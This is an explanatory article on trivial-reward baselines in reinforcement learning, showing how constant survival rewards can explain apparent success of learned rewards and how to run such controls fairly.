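# Trivial-reward baselines: testing whether a learned reward does more than pay an agent for staying alive

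## Learned rewards and why they need a control

A trivial-reward baseline is a control experiment in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A programmer usually writes the reward by hand. When that isn't possible, researchers instead fit a reward to human data, such as recordings of people doing the task. To test this learned reward, they train one agent on it and another, under the same conditions, on a reward that contains no information about the task, such as +1 at every step. Then they compare how well the two agents do the actual task.

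The comparison is useful because the +1 agent often does well. In many video games and simulated robot tasks, the run ends when something goes wrong. An agent that earns +1 per step learns to avoid these failures, and in some of these tasks that is most of what there is to learn. In those tasks, a good score from an agent with a learned reward is weak evidence that the reward captured the task.

### Agents, rewards and episodes

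The agent acts in an *environment*, such as a game emulator, a physics simulator or a room with a real robot in it. At each time step, the agent receives the current *state* (such as the positions and speeds of a robot's joints, or the last few frames of a game) and picks an *action*. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the *reward*. The agent's *policy* is its rule for picking actions, which assigns a probability to each action in every state. In modern systems the policy is a neural network, and training changes the network's weights so that actions that led to more reward become more likely.

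Training aims at the *return*, which adds up the rewards of a whole run:

$$g = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \cdots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$, the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a common choice, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as the same reward now. Because the return adds up rewards over time, an action that earns nothing immediately can still be the best one, such as moving a paddle toward the spot where a ball will land two seconds later.

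An *episode* is one run from a starting state to an end, and a *trajectory* is the record of states and actions along the way. An episode ends by *termination* when something happens in the environment, such as the robot falling, the player dying or the agent reaching the goal. It ends by *truncation* when an outside time limit runs out. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024), a paper on a widely used library of environments, illustrates the difference with a car that has to finish a fixed number of laps. If crossing the finish line terminates the episode, the agent loses nothing by driving so fast that the car would crash just beyond the line. If crossing it truncates the episode, the agent learns to drive as though the race continued, which is slower and safer.

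The car drives differently because of how training algorithms handle the last step. Most of them keep a running estimate of the future return from each state. After a termination, no more reward can come, so the algorithm sets the future return to zero. (Textbooks model this as an *absorbing state*, an imaginary state with zero reward that the agent enters at the end and never leaves.) After a truncation, the agent could have continued to collect reward, so the algorithm uses its estimate. Suppose the estimate for the last state is 50 and $\gamma$ is 0.99. If time ran out, the agent's last action gets credit for that step's reward plus $0.99 \times 50 = 49.5$. If the robot fell over, the action gets credit for that step's reward only.

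Older versions of OpenAI Gym, the library that Gymnasium replaced, merged both kinds of ending into one "done" signal, and programmers regularly treated a time limit as a death. The Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits*, in Gymnasium's documentation, gives the correct rule and adds that a time limit counts as termination if it is part of the task itself and the agent can see how much time remains. Newer libraries such as *Jaxnasium* (2026) keep the two signals apart.

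Termination also carries information about the task, because the environment's designer chose to end the episode after a fall or a lost game. The agent receives zero reward after termination, so this choice affects its training under any reward that is not zero everywhere.

### Where a learned reward comes from

The *true reward* is the score by which people judge performance on a task. In a video game, it is the number at the top of the screen. For most tasks outside games, nobody can write it down. Even a robot fitting a peg into a hole using camera images usually needs a learned reward, according to *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020). Research on reward learning still relies heavily on games and simulators because they have a true reward, which experimenters hide from the agent during training and then use to grade the result.

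Some methods learn a reward from demonstrations, which are trajectories of a person or a competent policy. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward under which the demonstrated behaviour is optimal. Many rewards meet this requirement. A reward of zero everywhere meets it for any demonstration, since it makes all behaviour equally good, so every method needs a further assumption to choose among the candidates. *Adversarial imitation learning* trains a classifier, the *discriminator*, to distinguish the expert's steps from the agent's, and gives the agent more reward for steps that the discriminator rates as more expert-like. The discriminator keeps training on the agent's latest behaviour, so the reward and the policy change together.

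Other methods start from preferences. A person looks at two trajectories, or short clips of them, and picks the better one. A neural network $\hat R$ assigns a reward to every state, and the method adds these up over each clip and turns the two sums into a probability:

$$P(B \text{ beats } A) = \frac{\exp \hat R(B)}{\exp \hat R(A) + \exp \hat R(B)}$$

If the sums are 3 for clip A and 5 for clip B, the formula gives B an 88% chance of being preferred. Training adjusts the network to give higher probabilities to the clips people preferred. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, replaced the human judge with an automatic ranking. They trained a policy to copy a demonstrator, mixed more and more random actions into the copy, and ranked the results by noise level, assuming that noisier play is worse.

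A strict ranking rules out the all-zero reward, and any other constant reward if the clips are equally long, but it does not determine the overall level of the reward. Adding the same number to every step's reward cancels out of the formula when two clips have equal length. A reward that runs from 0 to 1 can therefore fit the same preferences as well as one that runs from −1 to 0. In a game that ends when the player dies, the two may train very different agents, because the first makes every extra step of life a gain and the second makes it a loss.

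### The usual test and its gap

Researchers usually evaluate a learned reward by training a policy on it and examining what the policy does. Gleave and colleagues call this the rollout method (a rollout is a trajectory produced by running a policy). Where a true reward exists, researchers can use it to score the policy. Brown and colleagues, for instance, trained agents on their learned rewards for 50 million frames per Atari game with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard training algorithm. They did three runs with different random seeds and reported the best run's average true score over 20 episodes. Across seven Atari games and two simulated robots, their agents beat the best demonstration in every task except Pong.

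A bad result on this test is hard to interpret. The reward may be wrong, or it may be fine and the training algorithm may have failed to find a good policy for it. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) raises this problem as a reason to inspect rewards directly.

A flawed learned reward can also produce good test results. Gleave and colleagues give an example with three outcomes, where the user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks C above B. As long as the agent can reach A, it does so, and the test doesn't reveal the error. If A is blocked, the agent goes to C, the worst outcome. In much of the literature, researchers judge a learned reward by the policy trained alongside it. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) reports that some rewards that look fine by that measure cannot train a new policy from scratch.

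In both of those cases, changing the environment or retraining from scratch reveals the error. Trivial rewards address a problem that these changes may not reveal. An agent trained from scratch in the right environment may reach a high true score even when the learned reward has little to do with the task.

An agent may score highly because its learned reward is higher in states where the task is going well, as researchers hope, or simply because the reward is positive. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, point out that a reward that is always above zero acts as a *survival bonus*, because the agent gains reward for each step on which the episode has not ended, however well or badly the discriminator classifies. They add that this makes it hard to attribute the agent's performance to the learned reward. Robotics engineers include survival bonuses on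 purpose. *HuMBLE* (2026), on robot locomotion, has a constant positive term at each step to discourage early endings. That bonus is visible in the paper's formula, but one inside a neural network is easy to miss.

A high score can also come from the training algorithm or the data rather than the learned reward. A strong algorithm explores widely and can learn competent behaviour from a very poor signal in some environments. As for the data, Kostrikov and colleagues followed earlier practice and kept only every twentieth step of their expert trajectories, because simply copying the expert's actions is competitive with adversarial imitation when the full trajectories are available. If they had kept every step, a high score would have owed a good deal to the quality of the recordings. The same worry applies, probably more strongly, when an agent learns only from a stored dataset in which most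 of the behaviour is already good.

Comparing the learned reward with the true one directly, without training any agent, avoids some of this. Gleave and colleagues proposed EPIC, a distance between reward functions. More recently, *FOUNDER* (2025) reported a rank correlation between learned and true rewards, and *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) scored rewards by how they rank whole trajectories. These measures are useful, but they can miss the error at issue here. EPIC is designed to ignore any constant added to every step's reward, because the underlying theory assumes endless episodes, where such a constant does not change which policy is best. But when a fall ends the episode and the rewards stop, the same constant can determine whether a robot learns to stay upright or to fall at once. Ranking whole trajectories by total reward has a different weakness,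 because a reward of +1 per step ranks them rather well if longer trajectories also have higher true rewards.

Testing a learned reward requires a control agent that is trained on a trivial reward instead, with the environment, training algorithm, amount of training and any stored data kept the same. If the trivial reward is +1 at every step, the control agent still receives positive reward and still loses future reward when an episode ends, but its reward does not otherwise depend on what it does. If its true score matches that of the agent trained on the learned reward, the score gives no reason to believe that what the reward model learned about the task mattered.

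The Atari game Breakout shows how this can happen. The player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball up at a wall of bricks. Each brick the ball hits disappears and adds points. The player loses a life when the ball gets past the paddle, and the game ends when no lives are left. Suppose an agent never sees the score and receives a reward of +1 for each step it stays alive. Once the ball is moving, the agent must keep getting the paddle under it to stay alive, and each time the paddle sends the ball back up, the ball hits more bricks and the score rises. A learned reward that correctly valued broken bricks would train the same paddle movements, and a badly wrong one that happened to be positive everywhere quite possibly would too. The final score would look much the same in all three cases.

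Three groups made the point within a year. In August 2018, Burda, Edwards and colleagues wrote in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* that a reward of +1 per step alive is enough for a high score in Breakout, so they hid the ends of episodes from their own agents. In September 2018, Kostrikov and colleagues showed that a simulated one-legged robot could learn to hop tolerably well using the output of an untrained discriminator as its reward. In July 2019, Brown and colleagues compared their learned reward with a control of +1 per step, which they called the "live-long baseline", on all seven of their Atari games. They found that the control did better than the learned reward only in Pong.

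## How a constant reward can teach an agent to play

When every step pays the same, an agent can raise its return only by changing how long the episode lasts. If each step pays a constant $c$ and the episode terminates after $T$ steps, the return is

$$g = c + \gamma c + \gamma^2 c + \cdots + \gamma^{T-1} c$$

Multiplying this sum by $\gamma$ moves every term one place to the right. Subtracting the product from the original sum cancels all but two terms and leaves $(1-\gamma)\,g = c - \gamma^T c$, so

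$$g = c\,\frac{1-\gamma^T}{1-\gamma}$$

With $c = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the formula gives these values:

| Steps until termination | Return | Gain from one more step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 63.4 | 0.37 |
| 500 | 99.3 | 0.007 |
| 1,000 | 100.0 | 0.00004 |

The return never passes 100, however long the episode. If an agent 10 steps from death finds a way to survive for 500 steps, its return rises from 9.6 to 99.3. An agent that already has 500 steps ahead of it gains less than 1 by doubling that number. Avoiding imminent death therefore raises the return far more than extending an already long life.

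The agent can still survive for a long time, because the count starts again from each state it reaches. A danger 500 steps away has almost no effect on what the agent does now, but it has a large effect once it is 10 steps away. The agent can therefore dodge one danger after another, as long as a late dodge still works. It learns much less about dangers that require early preparation. How early, in seconds, depends on how long each step lasts. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper, for which a million steps last about two hours, so a hundred steps take less than a second.

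A constant reward can't separate good actions from bad ones by itself, since it is the same after all of them. But most training algorithms also keep a running estimate of future return, and when the constant reward is positive, this estimate becomes a prediction of how long the agent will survive. In Breakout with one life left, for example, an agent whose paddle is too far from the falling ball may have 10 steps to live. With a reward of 1 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, the estimate is then about 10. If the paddle is under the ball, the agent may have 200 steps to live, and the estimate is about 87. Moving the paddle into place raises the estimate, so training makes that action more likely.

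When chance affects the length of the episode, the agent maximises the average discounted return, which can differ from the average lifetime. An episode that always lasts 100 steps has a return of 63. One that is equally likely to last 1 step or 1,000 steps has an average return of about 50, although its average lifetime is five times as long. Discounting therefore makes a constant reward favour safe play over risky play that sometimes leads to a very long episode.

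### Why the constant matters only if episodes can end

The formula above assumes that the agent receives nothing after termination. It helps to drop that assumption for a moment and give the agent a final value $v$ when the episode ends. The return then becomes $g = c(1-\gamma^T)/(1-\gamma) + \gamma^T v$, which rearranges to

$$g = \frac{c}{1-\gamma} + \gamma^T\left(v - \frac{c}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

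The first term is the reward the agent would receive by living forever, and is the same for every policy. Behaviour can affect only the second term, through the episode length $T$. If ending is worth less than living forever, the bracket is negative, and a longer episode reduces this loss. If ending is worth more, the agent does best by ending the episode as soon as it can.

In *Bridging the Gap between Total and Discounted Return Maximization in Reinforcement Learning*, Yin, Wen and colleagues (2024) prove a version of this result for environments without randomness. With a reward of +1 per step and $\gamma = 0.99$, the threshold is 100, so an agent that received a reward of 150 for dying would try to die at once.

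In practice $v$ is nearly always zero, and then the best policy depends only on the sign of $c$. A positive constant favours long episodes, a negative one favours short episodes, and zero favours neither. The size of the constant can still affect how smoothly training runs.

If every episode has the same length $T$, every policy gets the same return, so the agent can't learn anything from a constant reward, whether positive or negative. The same is true if the agent isn't told when an episode ends. Burda and colleagues hid the endings from their agents and let the estimate of future return continue past death into the next game. With a constant reward of +1, every state would then have a value of 100, and no action would be better than another.

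A time limit alone doesn't let a constant reward teach the agent anything, provided that the algorithm treats the limit as a truncation. Pardo and colleagues trained Hopper in episodes of only 200 steps, with the algorithm still estimating future reward beyond the limit, and the trained robot could hop for at least a million steps. For another robot, the algorithm treated the limit as a real ending, and the robot could see how much time remained. Near the end of an episode, this robot threw itself forward and fell, gaining a little distance. Both robots earned reward for moving as well as for staying up, so neither experiment isolates the constant reward. But the fall is what the formula predicts for the survival part of the reward, since a robot with no time left loses no survival reward by falling.

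*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) includes perhaps the smallest environment in which the sign of a constant reward matters. It has three states. The agent can move back and forth between the first two until time runs out, or move to the third, which ends the episode. The true reward is +1 everywhere in one version of the task and −1 everywhere in the other. The researchers gave imitation algorithms demonstrations from an optimal expert, hid the true reward, and compared the resulting policies.

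Three implementations of the same adversarial imitation algorithm gave different results on two tasks. Two of them matched the expert when the task required long episodes but did worse than random behaviour when it required short ones. The third succeeded only in the task with short episodes. The demonstrations showed the right behaviour in both tasks, so each implementation had a built-in bias toward long or short episodes that the data did not overcome. Testing only the task that required long episodes would have made two of the three appear to work perfectly.

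### Adding a constant to a correct reward

Suppose a reward is already correct, and a constant $b$ is added to it at every step. The return of an episode that lasts $T$ steps changes by $b(1-\gamma^T)/(1-\gamma)$. If all episodes have the same length, every policy's return changes by the same amount, so the best policy remains the best. If the lengths differ, a positive $b$ adds more to longer episodes, which can change how the policies rank.

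A delivery game in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) shows how badly this can go. The agent drives around a grid and loses 1 point for each ordinary road cell it enters. It gains 50 points for reaching the destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep, and either event ends the episode. Rewards are not discounted. If the destination is 10 steps away and a sheep is 2 steps away, driving to the destination returns $-9 + 50 = 41$, and hitting the sheep returns $-1 - 50 = -51$.

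Subtracting 12 from every step changes the two returns to −79 and −75, so the agent now does better by hitting the sheep. Adding 2 instead makes each step on the road earn 1 point, so the agent can collect an unlimited total by driving around and never delivering anything. Neither change alters the difference between the rewards of any two steps, and neither would matter if the game always lasted the same number of steps.

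A reward learned from preferences can contain a mistake like this without anyone noticing, because a constant cancels out when people compare clips of equal length. In Knox and colleagues' experiments on grid worlds that terminate, the standard method of learning from preferences failed catastrophically without a fix, with both simulated and human preferences.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) describes one remedy, which is to add steps in the absorbing state to the training data. The absorbing state is an imaginary state that follows termination and always has zero reward. If one of two 10-step clips terminates after 3 steps, its remaining 7 steps are in the absorbing state. Adding a constant $b$ to the reward for every step before termination then raises that clip's total by $3b$ and the other's by $10b$. The constant no longer cancels, so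 a person's choice between the clips provides some information about it.

De Asis, Elsayed and He (2026), in *Extending Differential Temporal Difference Methods for Episodic Problems*, correct for the constant during training instead. They wanted to subtract the average reward at every step, which speeds up learning in endless tasks but can change which policy is best when episodes terminate. Their correction subtracts $b$ on ordinary steps and $b/(1-\gamma)$ on the step that ends the episode. With $b = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, it subtracts 100 on the last step, which equals the discounted sum of subtracting 1 at every step forever. The total discounted subtraction is therefore 100 for an episode of any length, so the ranking of policies doesn't change.

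The live-long baseline, by contrast, adds 1 to the all-zero reward at every step and makes no correction at the end of the episode. The agent learns from this reward only because that correction is missing.

A constant reward can affect learning even when it doesn't change which policy is best. De Asis and colleagues point out that shaping the reward with a constant resembles changing the agent's initial values. If those values are zero and every step gives a reward of −1, actions the agent has tried soon look worse than those it hasn't, which encourages it to try new ones. With a reward of +1, the actions it has tried look better, and it may settle early on a mediocre policy. A constant-reward baseline could therefore do poorly for reasons unrelated to how the reward ranks policies by episode length.

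### CartPole and MountainCar

Two small tasks common in introductions to reinforcement learning show the effects of positive and negative constant rewards. In CartPole, a pole stands on a cart that can move left or right along a track. The episode ends if the pole tips too far or the cart runs off the track. The true reward is +1 for each step, which is also the live-long baseline's reward, so a learned reward can't supply any information that the baseline lacks. An agent that balances the pole for 500 steps has a discounted return of 99.3, and one that drops it after 10 steps has 9.6.

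Another formulation of the task gives a reward of zero on every step and −1 when the pole falls. In the second formula above, $c = 0$ and $v = -1$, so the return is $-\gamma^T$, which is again higher for longer episodes. The two rewards rank policies in the same order because the order depends on whether continuing is worth more than ending.

In MountainCar, a car sits in a valley with an engine too weak to drive straight up the slope, so it has to rock back and forth to build enough speed to reach the goal at the top. The true reward is −1 per step until it gets there. If the car reaches the goal in 100 steps, its discounted return is about −63, and if it never does, the return is −100. A reward of +1 per step reverses the order, because reaching the goal in 100 steps gives a return of about 63, while staying in the valley forever gives 100. An idle policy is therefore one of the best that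 an agent trained on this reward can find.

For these tasks, an algorithm only has to learn whether the reward is positive or negative, and a random guess would be right half the time. The documentation for imitation, an open-source library of algorithms for imitation and reward learning, calls this "a single bit: the sign of the reward". It adds that success at learning one bit predicts very little about how an algorithm will do in the real world, where tasks rarely have such an informative ending. Most of the information that a learned reward appears to contain about CartPole was already in the rule that a fallen pole ends the episode.

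The single-bit claim needs a qualification, because a learned reward is rarely an exact constant, and a positive reward that varies a lot can train the wrong behaviour. Suppose a reward model gives 0.05 for each step on which the pole is upright and 10 for the step on which it falls. Every reward is positive, but balancing forever earns a discounted return of only 5, so the agent does better by dropping the pole at once. For positive rewards that vary between states, the guarantee in Yin and colleagues requires a penalty for ending the episode, and the penalty must be larger when the rewards vary more. The sign is sufficient when the learned reward is fairly flat, which is a much weaker requirement than representing the task correctly.

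A constant reward with the correct sign also doesn't guarantee that the agent finds a good policy. In MountainCar, every episode that reaches the time limit earns the same total reward, so the agent must reach the goal by exploring before it can learn that doing so is better. Whether it gets there depends on the training algorithm and the amount of training.

### When living longer means scoring more

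A constant positive reward trains an agent to prolong its episodes, without using the true score. The agent therefore learns to score well only when, among the policies it can find, those that live longer also score more.

*On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (2018) describes an early constant-reward baseline, in which Atari agents received the game score plus a constant "live bonus" at each step. They were compared with agents that had a learned bonus. The reasoning was that an agent that lives longer has more chances to score. That is plausible for many games, but the agent also has to use those chances. These agents had a reason to, because the game score was still part of their reward. An agent trained on +1 alone has no such reason, so it scores only if scoring happens as a side effect of staying alive.

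In Breakout, surviving longer also earns points, since the paddle movements that keep the ball in play also send it into the bricks. A player could perhaps keep the ball bouncing while breaking very few bricks, but an agent is unlikely to find such a policy early in training, because ordinary play is a much easier way to survive. The condition therefore covers only policies that the agent can find, since a policy that survives without scoring does no harm if training never reaches it. In MountainCar with +1, such a policy is the easiest to learn, so the constant reward fails to teach the task. Brown and colleagues give this explanation for the failure of their baseline in the racing game Enduro and the submarine game Seaquest, where an agent can prolong the episode indefinitely by doing nothing.

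Simulated walking is an intermediate case. A robot that falls over can't walk, so at first longer episodes and better walking go together. Once the robot can stand, it can survive without taking another step. Pardo and colleagues saw this in Hopper when they trained an agent without discounting and without showing it the remaining time. The robot actively held its position and collected the survival bonus, although it would have earned more by also moving forward.

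*Learning to Locomote* (2020) reports an experiment on the size of the survival bonus. The researchers trained a simulated two-legged walker with bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 per step, alongside the rest of its reward, and tested all three versions without the bonus. The version trained with a bonus of 1 did clearly best. The one trained with no bonus had trouble discovering even a basic gait, while the one trained with a bonus of 5 collected the bonus and neglected the other parts of the reward.

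The formula for the return suggests a reason for the last result. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a robot that falls loses up to 100 in future bonuses when the bonus is 1, and up to 500 when it is 5. If trying to walk makes the robot somewhat more likely to fall, the larger bonus can make standing still the better policy. The result comes from one walker and one training algorithm, so the best value of 1 probably doesn't carry over to other robots. But it fits the condition, since survival helped the robot learn to walk up to the point where it could survive without walking.

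Whether the condition holds depends on the environment. The reward of +1 is the same in Breakout, Enduro and MountainCar, so it can't explain why the agent succeeds in one and fails in another. The difference comes from what ends an episode and what earns points, both of which the environment's designer chose. Changing what ends an episode can also change the result, even if the reward stays the same. If Enduro ended whenever the car stood still for a few seconds, an agent trained on +1 would have to drive to stay alive, and would probably start to score.

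## Choosing the trivial rewards and running them fairly

The constant reward that is the hardest control to beat also depends on how episodes end. It is +1 per step if they end in failure and −1 per step if they end in success. Other trivial rewards are worth running too, because a learned reward differs from a constant in several ways. It varies from state to state, a neural network produces it, and the clips used to train it may matter as much as people's judgments about them.

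| Trivial reward | What a high true score would suggest |
|---|---|
| +1 at every step | Staying alive is most of the task |
| −1 at every step | Ending the episode quickly is most of the task |
| 0 at every step | The starting policy or the stored data is already good |
| Fresh random numbers | Their average is enough, and the noise does little harm |
| Untrained reward network | The form of the network's output is enough |
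| Reward model trained on shuffled labels | The human judgments were not needed |

How well the −1 control does depends on how episodes can end. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) discusses two small grid worlds where an episode can end only at the goal. An imitation method with an always-negative reward can solve both. If an episode can end in several ways, a negative reward favours whichever ending comes first, even if that is a fatal mistake. An experimenter who can't tell beforehand which sign suits a task should run and report both, because reporting only the better one gives the control a bit of information about the task.

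A reward of zero gives the agent nothing to pursue, so its score shows how good its starting point was. An agent that starts with random weights will usually stay close to random play, but one that starts as a copy of the demonstrator may score much higher. In that case, the learned reward should be credited only with the improvement on that score. A zero reward is also informative when an agent learns from stored data, because the data alone can produce good behaviour.

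If the experimenter draws a new random reward at every step, the noise averages out over many episodes, and the agent in effect trains on the mean. Rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 amount to a noisy +0.5 per step, and rewards drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 amount to a noisy zero. A report of this control should therefore state the mean.

An untrained reward network instead gives each state a fixed, arbitrary value. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) uses such a network as an example of an "uninformed" reward, one that contains no information about the environment or the true reward. An agent trained on it optimises an essentially arbitrary objective. The average reward may be less arbitrary, though. If the raw outputs start near zero and then pass through a sigmoid, which squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1, every state gets a reward of about 0.5, and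 the control is close to a live-long baseline. Each random initialisation gives a different reward, so several networks are better than one.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* also defines the "primordial value", the best expected true performance that an agent can reach by optimising an uninformed reward. This suggests a fairly demanding standard in which a learned reward should beat the strongest trivial reward, not just a typical one.

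Shuffled labels come closest to isolating the effect of the human judgments. The experimenter keeps the same pairs of clips and the same network, but picks the preferred clip in each pair at random. The equivalent in adversarial imitation is to randomise which steps the discriminator treats as the expert's.

Shuffled labels produce a different control depending on when training stops. Brown and colleagues stopped training their reward model once its error on held-out data had failed to improve in six consecutive checks. Shuffled labels contain nothing that carries over to new data, so this rule would probably stop training early and leave the network nearly untrained. Training for a fixed number of updates is also defensible, but it would let the network memorise noise.

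Running all six controls on seven games with five seeds each takes 210 training runs. If that is too many, the constant with the more plausible sign should come first, and shuffled labels probably second.

### Splitting a learned reward into its average and the rest

A learned reward is the sum of its average, which rewards the agent for surviving, and its variation around that average, which depends on the state. Training separate agents on the full reward, the average alone and the reward minus its average would show which part produces the score. This proposal follows from the arithmetic of returns and is not an established practice.

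In an invented example, the learned reward averages 0.6 per step and the discount factor is 0.99. A cautious policy survives for 500 steps and earns 0.55 per step, while a bold policy survives for 100 steps and earns 0.75 per step.

| Policy | Return under the learned reward | Under the average alone | Under the learned reward minus its average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 54.6 | 59.6 | −5.0 |
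| Bold | 47.5 | 38.0 | 9.5 |

The learned reward ranks the cautious policy higher only because the average reward favours survival. The differences it assigns between individual states favour the bold policy, but the effect of survival outweighs them.

The returns in each row add up, but the true scores of three trained agents won't, because each agent learns a different policy. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that random play scores 10 and the agent trained on the full learned reward scores 90. If training on the average alone gives 88 and training on the remainder gives 15, the reward for survival explains the result. If the average gives 20 and the remainder 85, the differences in reward between states explain it. If both score above 80, either part is enough in this environment, and we can't tell from the true score which one mattered.

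The main difficulty is that the average reward changes as the policy changes. Suppose it is 0.3 under early play and 0.6 under the trained policy. Subtracting 0.6 gives early steps a reward of about −0.3, so the agent may learn to die before it finds anything better. Subtracting 0.3 leaves a survival bonus of about 0.3 at the end of training. A running average avoids both problems but keeps changing the reward during training. *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) found that a changing estimate of the average adds variance to the updates. It is probably best to repeat the run with a few fixed values and trust only a result that holds for all of them.

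The correction by De Asis and colleagues adds a matching adjustment on the last step. It would be unsuitable here because it preserves the ranking of policies, and so would leave the reward for survival in place.

Adding a constant to every reward can also affect learning for purely numerical reasons. Naik and colleagues added constants from −8 to 8 to the rewards in a queue-management task that never ends, where a constant can't change which policy is best. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action, still behaved very differently across the versions. A gap between the agents in the three-run comparison may therefore be partly due to the size of the rewards.

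### Matching the conditions

The control and the learned-reward agent should share the training algorithm, policy network, starting weights, seeds and number of frames. Brown and colleagues ran their live-long control with the same set-up as their own method, using the default PPO settings throughout.

Many experimenters tune their settings, and this can easily favour the learned reward. If someone tries twenty learning rates with the learned reward and then runs +1 once at the winning rate, the control has had no tuning of its own. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) compares reward functions more fairly. To avoid crediting a reward for luck or for one favourable setting, it trained three algorithms on every reward, searched the same grid of six learning rates and three exploration rates, used ten seeds, and averaged over all the trained agents. This takes 540 runs per reward,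 which is realistic only in small environments. In larger ones, giving each reward the same tuning budget is a reasonable substitute.

Choosing among several learned rewards is also a form of tuning. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) uses one seed to search for a good reward and further seeds to evaluate it. The environment's default reward goes through the same multi-seed evaluation. A reward that does well only on the seed used to find it may have produced one good policy by chance. The same precaution applies to any learned reward that an experimenter picked by its true score.

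Differences in reward scale are easy to overlook, but they can change the size of the training updates. At a discount factor of 0.99, a learned reward that averages 0.6 leads to value estimates of up to about 60, while a constant reward of +1 leads to estimates of up to 100. Setting the constant to the learned reward's average removes most of this difference.

### Settings that silently change the control

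Atari experimenters can end a training episode whenever the player loses a life, or only when the game is over. The choice greatly affects how strongly a constant reward favors survival. Suppose a player has three lives of 200 steps each, is about to lose the first, and could make a move that gains another 200 steps. If the episode ends only when the game is over, the move raises the discounted return from 98.2 to 99.8. If it ends with each lost life, the move raises the return from 0 to 86.6, a gain more than fifty times as large. Brown and colleagues do not state which rule they used in training, so it is unclear how strong a signal their control received.

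The step limit matters most for agents that survive longest. Pardo and colleagues say that agents hardly ever reach the five-minute limit in a common Atari benchmark, but an agent trained on +1 probably would. The limit also affects the true score, since an agent that scores slowly but never dies gets twice as many points in ten minutes as in five.

Treating the time limit as a termination, the mistake that the Farama Foundation's guide corrects, especially distorts this control. With a reward of +1 per step, the training target for a safe state can be close to 100 in the middle of an episode but is 1 when time runs out. Pardo and colleagues explain that an agent that isn't told how much time is left learns roughly an average of these targets. The error grows as agents improve and reach the limit more often, so it can hold back a good live-long agent more than a mediocre competitor.

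Reward normalisation can remove the control. If the code subtracts a running mean from the rewards, +1 becomes 0, and the live-long baseline becomes a zero-reward baseline. Naik and colleagues warn about the same effect in a grid world that gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the goal, where the subtraction makes every reward zero and all policies equally good. They designed the method for tasks that never end. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) reports that in such tasks it completely removes the harm from a large offset shared by all rewards, but a live-long baseline's reward consists entirely of that offset.

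Dividing by a standard deviation keeps the sign, so a reward of +1 stays positive. The reward wrapper in Gymnasium divides each reward by the standard deviation of a running discounted return and does not subtract the mean. Stable-Baselines3, a widely used collection of training algorithms, does the same and then clips the result to between −10 and 10.

Written descriptions of reward normalisation can be misleading. The summary in Gymnasium's code is "Normalizes the rewards to a mean and standard deviation", but the code doesn't subtract the mean. Brown and colleagues describe their normalisation for simulated robots in similar words, so it's unclear from their description whether it would have removed a constant. Logging the reward that the training algorithm receives is a safer check.

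Division can still greatly change the size of a constant reward. Suppose an agent earns +1 per step and always survives to a 1,000-step limit. Stable-Baselines3 restarts its running return after every episode, so the return repeatedly climbs from 1 to about 100. Its standard deviation stays near 20, so the agent receives about 0.05 per step. Gymnasium restarts the running return after a termination but not after a truncation, so in this example the return climbs once and stays near 100. Its standard deviation keeps shrinking, so the agent receives about 1.4 per step after a million steps, and more later.

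Code written for game scores sometimes replaces each reward with its sign. If a learned reward is always positive, this turns every value into +1, so an agent trained on it gets the same rewards as one trained on a constant positive reward.

The three-state environment by Freire and colleagues is a quick test for most of these problems. An agent trained there on a constant reward of +1 should keep moving between the first two states, and one trained on −1 should leave at once. If either agent behaves differently, the code has probably altered the constant or the handling of episode endings.

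### Seeds, intervals and decisions made in advance

Training the same agent twice with different random seeds can give very different scores, so a single run per reward is weak evidence of which reward is better. Reporting only the best of three seeds, as Brown and colleagues did, favours the reward whose scores vary more. Suppose two rewards both average 60 points, but the standard deviation across seeds is 20 for the first and 5 for the second. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of three seeds will average about 77 for the first and 64 for the second.

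Testing one trained agent over many episodes doesn't solve this. Twenty episodes give a good estimate of how well that agent plays, but not of how well an agent trained with another seed would play. That estimate depends on the number of independent training runs. Freire and colleagues used 15 seeds and published confidence intervals, and Pardo and colleagues used the same 10 seeds for each of their PPO tasks.

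Very small samples can't support much of a conclusion, even when all the runs agree. If two rewards were equally good, three pairs of runs would all favour the same one a quarter of the time. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), which tests random rewards on language models, reports a p-value of 0.5 when both of two runs improved. The p-value is the probability of a result at least that lopsided if each direction were equally likely. When all eight runs moved the same way, it was 0.0078, which was not significant after correction for the number of tests.

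The most useful number to report is a confidence interval for the difference between the two rewards. Suppose five seeds per reward give averages of 67 for the learned reward and 62 for the control, with a standard deviation of 9 in each group. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −8 to 18. The learned reward might be much better than the control or somewhat worse, so the experimenter can't claim that it is better or that the two are equal. With 25 seeds per reward and the same spread, the interval would extend about 5 points either side of the difference. Using the same seeds for both rewards is good practice, but it narrows the interval less than one might hope, because the runs diverge as soon as the agents act differently.

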